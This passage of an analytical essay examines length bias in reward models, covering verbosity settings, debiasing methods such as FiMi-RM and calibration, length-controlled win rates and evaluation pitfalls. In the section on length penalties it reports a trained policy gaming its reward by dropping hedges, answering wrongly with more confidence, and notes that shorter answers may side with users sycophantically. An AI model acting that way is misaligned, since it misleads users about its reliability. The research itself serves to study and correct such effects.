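Developers have begun to offer length as a setting. OpenAI's *GPT-5 New Params and Tools* describes a verbosity parameter for the GPT-5 series that can be set to low, medium (the default) or high. In one example, the same request for a poem about a boy and his first dog used 560 tokens at low, 849 at medium and 1,288 at high.

The setting changes content as well as length. When asked for a program that sorts a million random numbers, the model wrote a plain script at the low setting. At the high setting, it added a second sorting method, a check that the result was sorted, and usage notes. OpenAI writes that the setting preserves correctness and reasoning quality, but illustrates this with single examples rather than measurements. In the terms used earlier, a user who moves the setting from low to high gets the total effect of length, because the setting can't add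 information without also adding reading.

According to an OpenAI help page, verbosity influences the level of detail but sets no hard limits, and anyone who needs a minimum length should specify it in the prompt.

The written defaults are looser still. OpenAI's *Introducing the Model Spec* presents guidelines for how the company's models should behave, including the default "Be thorough but efficient, while respecting length limits". The guideline doesn't specify how much efficiency to give up for a more thorough answer. Anthropic's system prompt for Claude 3, which Yuan and colleagues quote, asked for concise responses to very simple questions and thorough ones to complex or open-ended questions. That rule is meant to meet the need implied by the question. Yuan and colleagues knew of no systematic evaluation of such prompts.

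### Whether choice removes the problem

If people could always say how long an answer should be, developers might not need to know whether true preference depends on length. A reward model would check that the answer had the requested length and otherwise compare content. Yuan and colleagues make a similar case for evaluation. They moved one model's length-controlled win rate between 23% and 29% just by asking it for different lengths, and argue that stating the length in the prompt removes the ambiguity about how long an answer should be.

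I think this works well for people who state a length, but it leaves most of the problem unsolved. Almost none of AlpacaEval's instructions include a length limit, and a model still has to choose a length for everyone else. Even at a fixed verbosity setting, answers vary in length, so a reward model may have to compare a 300-word answer with a 500-word one. To do this correctly, it needs the right weight on length for that question and setting.

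Someone other than the reader may also choose the length. OpenAI presents verbosity as a control for developers, so a company that builds a medical chatbot can set it to "low" for every user.

A developer also can't justify a default by pointing out that few people change it. Like Joe in the cafeteria, who takes whichever dessert is more prominent, users may accept medium because it is the default. The default is one of Bernheim and Rangel's ancillary conditions, so if most users would keep whichever of low, medium or high they were given, their inaction isn't evidence that they prefer any of the three.

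A developer could learn more by randomly assigning users different default lengths and counting how often they ask for a shorter or fuller answer. One argument for a short default is that users can ask for more if an answer is too short, but can't get back the time they spend reading one that is too long. But people can ask only for what they know is missing, so few requests for fuller answers wouldn't necessarily mean that the short ones were sufficient. The reader with a cough who gets the 100-word answer has no reason to ask about two warning signs it never mentioned.

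## How to tell whether a debiased reward model is better

Researchers usually test a debiased reward model either by measuring how often it agrees with people's choices on a fixed set of answer pairs, or by using it to select answers or train a policy and asking a judge to compare the results. Both tests can mislead if people truly value something that longer answers tend to have, because a correction that removes some of that value may leave the scores unchanged or even raise them.

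### Accuracy on fixed pairs

Zhao and colleagues tested their method, FiMi-RM, on about 5,000 pairs from Anthropic's dataset of helpful and harmless dialogue. They split the pairs by whether people had chosen the longer or shorter answer.

| Base model | Reward model | All pairs | Longer answer chosen | Shorter answer chosen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | Uncorrected | 70.1% | 80.7% | 56.9% |
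| Qwen2.5-7B | Length penalty | 70.5% | 79.8% | 59.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | ODIN | 70.1% | 78.6% | 59.5% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | FiMi-RM | 69.8% | 73.6% | 65.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | Uncorrected | 66.4% | 80.9% | 47.6% |
| Gemma2-9B | Length penalty | 67.3% | 79.4% | 51.8% |
| Gemma2-9B | ODIN | 67.8% | 76.8% | 56.7% |
| Gemma2-9B | FiMi-RM | 67.3% | 69.1% | 66.4% |

With Qwen, FiMi-RM's accuracy fell seven points on pairs where people had chosen the longer answer and rose nine points where they had chosen the shorter one. Zhao and colleagues say the loss shows that the model has stopped using length as a shortcut. A model that always preferred the longer answer would score 100% on the first group, whatever the answers' content, and because that group makes up 58% of the pairs, the shortcut also inflates overall accuracy. Bu and colleagues found a similar pattern with ODIN and length-balanced data, but concluded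 that the corrections had suppressed a legitimate preference for length.

These accuracies don't show which model is right. In round numbers, people chose the longer answer in 58 of every 100 pairs. The uncorrected Qwen model matched 47 of those choices and FiMi-RM matched 43. Of the 42 choices of the shorter answer, the uncorrected model matched 24 and FiMi-RM matched 28. Given these figures, the two models must disagree on at least eight pairs. If they disagree on exactly eight, the uncorrected model scores the longer answer higher in all eight, FiMi-RM scores the shorter one higher, and the raters side with each model four times.

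Suppose careful readers judged those eight pairs again, and the raters were right about all the others.

| Which answer is truly better in the eight pairs | Uncorrected model correct | FiMi-RM correct |
|---|---|---|
| The one the raters chose | 71 | 71 |
| The shorter one every time | 67 | 75 |
| The longer one every time | 75 | 67 |

The second row fits Zhao and colleagues' reading, and the third fits Bu and colleagues'. The published accuracies would be the same in all three cases because they depend only on what the original raters chose. Judging the disputed pairs again would help tell the three cases apart, unlike testing on more pairs with the same kind of label. It might not take much work, since eight in 100 is about 400 of the 5,000 pairs.

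Zhao and colleagues also treat similar accuracy on the two groups as a sign of better balance, but a perfect reward model can be more accurate on one group than the other, and a coin toss would be equally accurate on both. Suppose people choose the longer answer 80% of the time on 60 pairs and 30% of the time on another 40, which makes 48 + 12 = 60 times in all. A model that always picks the more popular answer agrees with 48 of the 60 choices of the longer answer, or 80%, and with 28 of the 40 choices of the shorter answer, or 70%.

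The figures also imply that FiMi-RM still scored the longer answer higher in about 57% of pairs with Qwen, down from 65% for the uncorrected model. That is close to the 58% rate at which people chose the longer answer, so the correction doesn't look extreme. But a good reward model doesn't have to match that rate, since it can consistently favour an answer that only a small majority of raters choose.

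### When one answer is known to be wrong

Mathematics problems avoid this difficulty, because a wrong solution is wrong whatever the raters think of its length. *One Bias After Another* tested five reward models on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems. A small Llama model attempted each problem 100 times, and the test used one wrong solution (184 words on average) and one correct solution (171 words) from those attempts. The same model then expanded the correct solution to an average of 477 words. A good reward model should score both correct versions above the wrong solution.

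| Reward model | Concise correct solution beats wrong one | Verbose correct solution beats wrong one | Correlation of reward with length on RewardBench 2 |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 49.5% | 83.7% | 0.61 |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 79.3% | 67.5% | 0.47 |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 84.9% | 71.0% | 0.30 |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 75.2% | 67.7% | 0.27 |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | 81.2% | 56.2% | 0.37 |

DeBERTa, the oldest of the five, shows the usual length bias. It failed to distinguish correct solutions from wrong ones of similar length, but it usually chose the correct one when that was much longer. The four newer models, which were at or near the top of the leaderboard when the team tested them, did worse when the correct solution was verbose. AllenAI's model did little better than chance. The paper suggests that developers overcorrected when they curated training data to remove a preference for verbosity,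 although the test doesn't isolate the cause.

This test can expose overcorrection without assuming that people don't care about length. A reader may find 477 words tedious for a school problem and still prefer the right answer to a shorter wrong one. The paper assumes that an unbiased model should show no gap, which is a stricter standard. A reward model that correctly deducted a little for reading time would also lose a few close comparisons. A drop of 25 points is much harder to justify, unless the rewriting introduced mistakes or made the solutions hard to follow.

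The last column of the table comes from RewardBench 2, a general benchmark, and pools answers to different prompts. By that measure, all five models favour longer answers. A developer who relied on this measure might add a length penalty to AllenAI's model, which already penalises long correct solutions too much.

The team's own correction illustrates the conflict. They found the direction in each model's internal activity that separates verbose solutions from concise ones, then removed it. For AllenAI's model, accuracy with verbose correct solutions rose from 56.2% to 75.5%, and accuracy with concise ones stayed about the same. But its pooled correlation between reward and length on RewardBench 2, a statistic that many debiasing methods try to reduce, also rose, from 0.37 to 0.44.

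Such a test is unusually easy to run in school mathematics. There is no equally clear way to mark an explanation of a legal dispute, and it is much less obvious how long that explanation should be.

### How evaluations control for length

For open-ended questions, researchers usually turn to win rates, and often control them for length because judges may favour longer answers.

AlpacaEval has GPT-4 compare a model's answers with those of a baseline model. *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, by Dubois and colleagues, fits a logistic regression to those judgements. The lead of model $m$ over baseline $b$ on instruction $x$ is

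$$d = (\theta_m - \theta_b) + \phi \tanh\!\left(\frac{l_m - l_b}{s}\right) + (\psi_m - \psi_b)\,\gamma_x$$

The first term is the difference in general quality. In the second, $l_m$ and $l_b$ are the lengths of the two answers, $s$ is the standard deviation of the length differences, and $\phi$ is the weight on length. The tanh function flattens out, so going from 1,000 extra words to 2,000 matters less than going from none to 1,000. The last term accounts for how hard the instruction is, where $\gamma_x$ is the difficulty and $\psi$ is how much it affects each model.

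To get the length-controlled win rate, Dubois and colleagues set the second term to zero, convert $d$ into a probability for each instruction and average the results. The weight $\phi$ comes from comparing instructions, so it will be positive if a model does better on the instructions where its answers are longest relative to the baseline's. As in Stiennon and colleagues' regression for summaries, it can include the value of extra content.

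Chatbot Arena uses a similar regression for people's votes. Tianle Li, Anastasios Angelopoulos and Wei-Lin Chiang describe it in *Does Style Matter?*, a 2024 blog post. They add style to the Bradley–Terry formula:

$$d = \beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k w_k z_k, \qquad z_k \propto \frac{f_{A,k} - f_{B,k}}{f_{A,k} + f_{B,k}}$$

Here $f_{A,k}$ is the amount of style feature $k$ in model A's answer. The features are length in tokens and the numbers of headings, lists and bold passages. If one answer has 300 tokens and the other 100, the fraction for length is 200/400, or 0.5, before standardisation. The weights $w_k$ are the same for all models, and the style-controlled ranking uses only the $\beta$ values. Length had a positive weight in people's votes, larger than that of any formatting feature.

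Both regressions estimate one effect of length for all the questions a model answers. *One Bias After Another* warns that an adjustment learned this way may not hold for new prompts, or for best-of-N, where the effect of length can differ between prompts.

### The charge of circularity

Suppose a developer removes everything that length predicts from a reward model's scores, then evaluates the resulting policy with a win rate adjusted the same way. If part of what they removed was valuable, the policy loses it and the evaluation doesn't count the loss. A high win rate then partly reflects the assumption, shared by the method and the test, that true preference is independent of length.

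In an example with invented numbers, an ordinary policy writes long answers, and the judge's regression gives it a lead over the baseline of 0.3 for quality and 0.4 for length. A debiased policy writes answers slightly shorter than the baseline's and gets 0.4 for quality and −0.1 for length.

| How much of the length term counts | Ordinary policy's win rate | Debiased policy's win rate |
|---|---|---|
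| All of it | 67% | 57% |
| Half of it | 62% | 59% |
| None of it | 57% | 60% |

The debiased policy does better only on the length-controlled win rate, shown in the last row. If half of the judge's preference for length reflected useful information, the ordinary policy would be better, and the length-controlled comparison would rank the two wrongly.

Defenders of length control can reasonably reply that it brought AlpacaEval closer to human opinion. Dubois and colleagues found that it raised the rank correlation between AlpacaEval's ranking of models and Chatbot Arena's from 0.94 to 0.98. They didn't adjust the Arena votes for length, so the standard they used didn't assume that preference is independent of length.

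The improvement shows that GPT-4 gave length more weight than the Arena's voters did, but it doesn't show that the voters gave length no weight. If GPT-4's weight were 0.5 and the voters' were 0.2, removing GPT-4's weight entirely would reduce the gap between them from 0.3 to 0.2. Keeping part of the length term might have matched the human ranking even better.

The argument for AlpacaEval's length adjustment uses raw Arena votes as the standard, but Arena's style control removes the part of those votes that correlates with length. Anyone who uses raw votes to validate AlpacaEval's adjustment therefore needs a separate reason to apply style control.

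A second reply is that some debiased reward models also do better when the evaluation doesn't control for length. Zhao and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the starting model's answers with answers selected by best-of-8 and with answers from policies trained by DPO. In each cell, the first figure is for the uncorrected reward model and the second is for FiMi-RM.

| Setting | Length-controlled win rate | Uncontrolled win rate | Mean length in tokens |
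|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-8, Qwen2.5-7B | 68.3% → 72.6% | 73.8% → 76.4% | 148 → 125 |
| Best-of-8, Gemma2-9B | 62.9% → 66.7% | 65.8% → 67.8% | 179 → 123 |
| DPO, Qwen2.5-7B | 58.6% → 62.2% | 61.7% → 67.3% | 254 → 174 |
| DPO, Gemma2-9B | 57.4% → 59.5% | 59.8% → 61.6% | 267 → 189 |

FiMi-RM's answers were shorter in every setting and still won more often. Length control can't explain those gains, and any bias GPT-4 has toward long answers would have made them smaller. With AlpacaEval's 805 instructions, a win rate near 75% has a margin of error of about three points, so some of the four gains could be due to chance, but it is less likely that all of them are. The DPO policies also scored higher on MT-Bench, a test of multi-turn conversation, and on IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions.

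Other methods in the same experiments were less consistently successful. In best-of-8 with Gemma, ODIN raised the length-controlled win rate by 0.6 points and lowered the uncontrolled one by 0.5. These changes are too small to mean much, but a paper could present the same result as a success or a failure by reporting only one of the two figures.

The uncontrolled gains are good evidence that the original reward models depended too much on length. They don't show that a reward model should ignore length, because removing all dependence on it can help whenever the bias is large compared with the true value of length. The judge was also GPT-4, and in Hu and colleagues' study people disliked concise answers even more than GPT-4 did, so human judges might have rated the shorter answers lower.

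### What a length penalty did to accuracy and confidence

A win rate can also miss changes that the judge doesn't notice. Lamparth and colleagues therefore measured factual accuracy and stated confidence after training with a length penalty. They trained Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct, a small open model, with GRPO, a relative of PPO that scores several answers to a prompt against one another. The reward was the score from the Skywork-Llama-8B model in the mathematics test, minus 0, 4 or 8 points for every 100 tokens. They ran each setting with four random seeds.

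| | No penalty | 8 points per 100 tokens |
|---|---|---|
| Mean length in tokens | 204 | 170 |
| Accuracy on TriviaQA, answered freely | 0.56 | 0.41 |
| Mean stated confidence | 0.80 | 0.84 |
| How well confidence separates right answers from wrong ones | 0.72 | 0.65 |

The last row gives the chance that a randomly chosen right answer is stated with more confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one, so 0.5 would mean that confidence doesn't help distinguish right answers from wrong ones. The penalised policy was wrong more often but sounded surer. Accuracy on MMLU, a multiple-choice test, didn't change. Training without the penalty left accuracy and confidence at their original levels, so the penalty caused the decline.

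Lamparth and colleagues call this reward bias substitution. When a developer stops a policy from gaining reward through one feature, the policy may gain it through another. Here the policy probably gained it by hedging less, because dropping "I'm not entirely sure" shortens an answer and makes it sound more confident. This reward model already penalized hedging. *One Bias After Another* reports that it scored a wrong answer higher without that kind of hedge in at least 90% of cases on each of four datasets.

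Shorter answers may also be more sycophantic. Lamparth and colleagues collected 14,375 responses from eight language models to Reddit posts in which other users had judged the poster to be at fault. Responses that took the poster's side were about 125 characters shorter than the rest, after adjusting for the model and the prompt. A length penalty could therefore encourage agreement with the user, although sycophancy didn't change significantly in the study's training runs.

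The experiment used only one policy with 3 billion parameters, one reward model and one set of training prompts. A larger policy might keep its factual accuracy when it writes less. How TriviaQA is scored could also matter. If a reply gets credit for naming the right answer anywhere, a shorter reply has fewer chances to do so.

The penalty was also severe. If we read the rewards on the Bradley–Terry scale, a deduction of 8 points means that people would choose an answer 100 tokens longer than an otherwise equal one only about once in 3,000 comparisons. Skywork-Llama-8B was a poor candidate for such a penalty because it already gave verbose correct solutions lower rewards. The result is strong evidence that penalising length can do harm, but it doesn't show how often more careful corrections such as FiMi-RM do the same.

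### Why scores on a fixed test set can't settle it

Lamparth and colleagues also prove that no score calculated from a fixed test set can always distinguish a successful correction from a harmful one. This holds even if the test uses the true value of every answer, so better labels wouldn't be enough.

The effect of a length correction depends on the model that a developer trains with it. Training changes how likely the model is to give each answer, so the outcome depends on what the model tended to write beforehand. A fixed test set contains the same answers whichever model the developer starts from, so a reward model's score on it doesn't reflect this difference.

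Their proof uses a simple case. Each answer has a length, a confidence and a quality, all normally distributed. The learned reward is the sum of the three, while the true value is quality alone. The correction removes length from the reward, which looks exactly right. After training with the drift penalty at strength $\lambda$, the correction changes average quality by

$$-\frac{\mathrm{Cov}(\text{length}, \text{quality})}{\lambda}$$

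The covariance between quality and length is positive if the starting model's longer answers tend to be better and negative if they tend to be worse. With $\lambda = 1$, removing length from the reward lowers average quality by 0.5 if the covariance is 0.5 and raises it by 0.5 if the covariance is −0.5. Confidence changes in the same way, according to its own covariance with length.

| The starting model's longer answers tend to be | Quality after the correction | Confidence after the correction | Outcome |
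|---|---|---|---|
| Worse | Rises | Unchanged | Success |
| Worse and more confident | Rises | Falls | Success with a side effect |
| Slightly better and more confident | Falls slightly | Falls | Substitution |
| Better | Falls | Unchanged | Overcorrection |

The test set and both reward models are the same in all four rows, so every test score is the same too.

In this example, removing length from the reward can make answers worse even though length has no value of its own. Rewarding length pulled the policy towards longer answers, which for some starting models happened to be better. So even if everyone agreed that extra words add no value when the content stays the same, a developer would still need to know whether the policy's longer answers tend to have better content.

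The theorem shows that fixed tests can fail, not that they usually do. It also assumes that the test answers come from a source other than the starting model. If they come from the starting model, a developer who knows $\lambda$ can reweight them to estimate what training will do. Lamparth and colleagues warn that this estimate becomes unreliable when training favours answers that the starting model rarely writes.

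A second theorem shows that a developer can tell the outcomes apart by comparing the policies trained before and after the correction, measuring both the true value of their answers and any other spurious features. Lamparth and colleagues recommend tracking at least length, confidence and sycophancy, and using two or more starting models from different families. Length-controlled AlpacaEval and Chatbot Arena compare trained models' answers but don't report side effects on other spurious features. None of the 30 published works on correcting biases that the team surveyed reported everything needed to confirm a success.

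However, the second theorem assumes that the true value of each answer is known. TriviaQA provides a reasonable substitute for that value because its questions have known answers. For open-ended questions, someone still has to decide whose judgement counts as true and whether to adjust it for length, which is the original dispute.

### Re-testing a published correction

A length correction can pass the usual test and still select worse answers. Lamparth and colleagues re-tested Huang and colleagues' calibration, which subtracts the average reward at each length, on the same five reward models as in the mathematics test. A small Llama model generated 64 answers to each prompt, and each reward model selected its highest-scoring answer.

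By the pooled measure, the calibration worked very well. On AlpacaEval, the average size of the correlation between reward and length fell from 0.316 to 0.037. But best-of-N chooses among answers to the same prompt, and the results there were quite different. The table gives the average correlation within prompts.

| Reward model | AlpacaEval, before → after | GSM8K, before → after | GSM8K accuracy, before → after |
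|---|---|---|---|
| DeBERTa | 0.168 → 0.048 | 0.297 → 0.015 | 32.8% → 32.3% |
| AllenAI-Llama-8B | −0.061 → −0.099 | 0.030 → 0.146 | 71.5% → 67.9% |
| Skywork-Llama-8B | 0.134 → −0.065 | 0.022 → 0.112 | 68.3% → 68.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-8B | 0.065 → −0.138 | −0.005 → 0.134 | 71.9% → 71.3% |
| Skywork-Qwen-0.6B | 0.088 → −0.228 | −0.024 → 0.074 | 65.8% → 66.2% |

On GSM8K, the calibration made the four newer models favour longer solutions to the same problem, which they had barely done before. One likely reason is that hard problems get both longer solutions and lower rewards. A curve fitted across all problems treats this pattern as a bias and raises the reward of every long solution. The accuracy of AllenAI's model fell by 3.6 percentage points, or about 29 of the 807 test problems.

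The length-controlled win rates on AlpacaEval were mixed. Answers selected after calibration beat those selected by the original reward 48.2% of the time for Skywork-Qwen-8B and 48.7% for AllenAI's model, both significantly below half. They won slightly more than half the time for the other three models, though only 50.07% for Skywork-Llama-8B.

Max Lamparth and Daniel Fein worked on both this paper and *One Bias After Another*, which gives the detailed figures and compares the calibration with the team's own method. The team's method did better overall, with an average accuracy of 62.8% on GSM8K, against 61.2% for the calibration and 62.1% for no correction. But it clearly failed for AllenAI's model on AlpacaEval. Although it brought the within-prompt correlation almost to zero, from −0.061 to −0.011, the selected answers won only 46.2% of comparisons with the original selections.

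A within-prompt correlation near zero doesn't guarantee better answers either. On GSM8K, both methods reduced DeBERTa's correlation from 0.297 to almost zero, but accuracy rose to 36.4% with the team's method and fell to 32.3% with the calibration. The correlation measures how much the reward still varies with length, not whether the reward has kept the information that identifies a correct answer.

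### Testing partial corrections

Most of these experiments compare no correction with a full one. Lamparth and colleagues suggest also testing partial corrections, to find out whether a harmful correction was simply too strong or had removed something useful.

The same approach could test whether removing all dependence on length is the right target. A developer could remove none, a quarter, half, three-quarters or all of a reward model's dependence on length, train a policy with each version, and have careful readers compare the answers without adjusting their choices for length. If readers preferred the policy with the full correction, that would support the assumption that preference is independent of length, for that kind of question and starting model. If they preferred a partial correction, some of the dependence was worth keeping.
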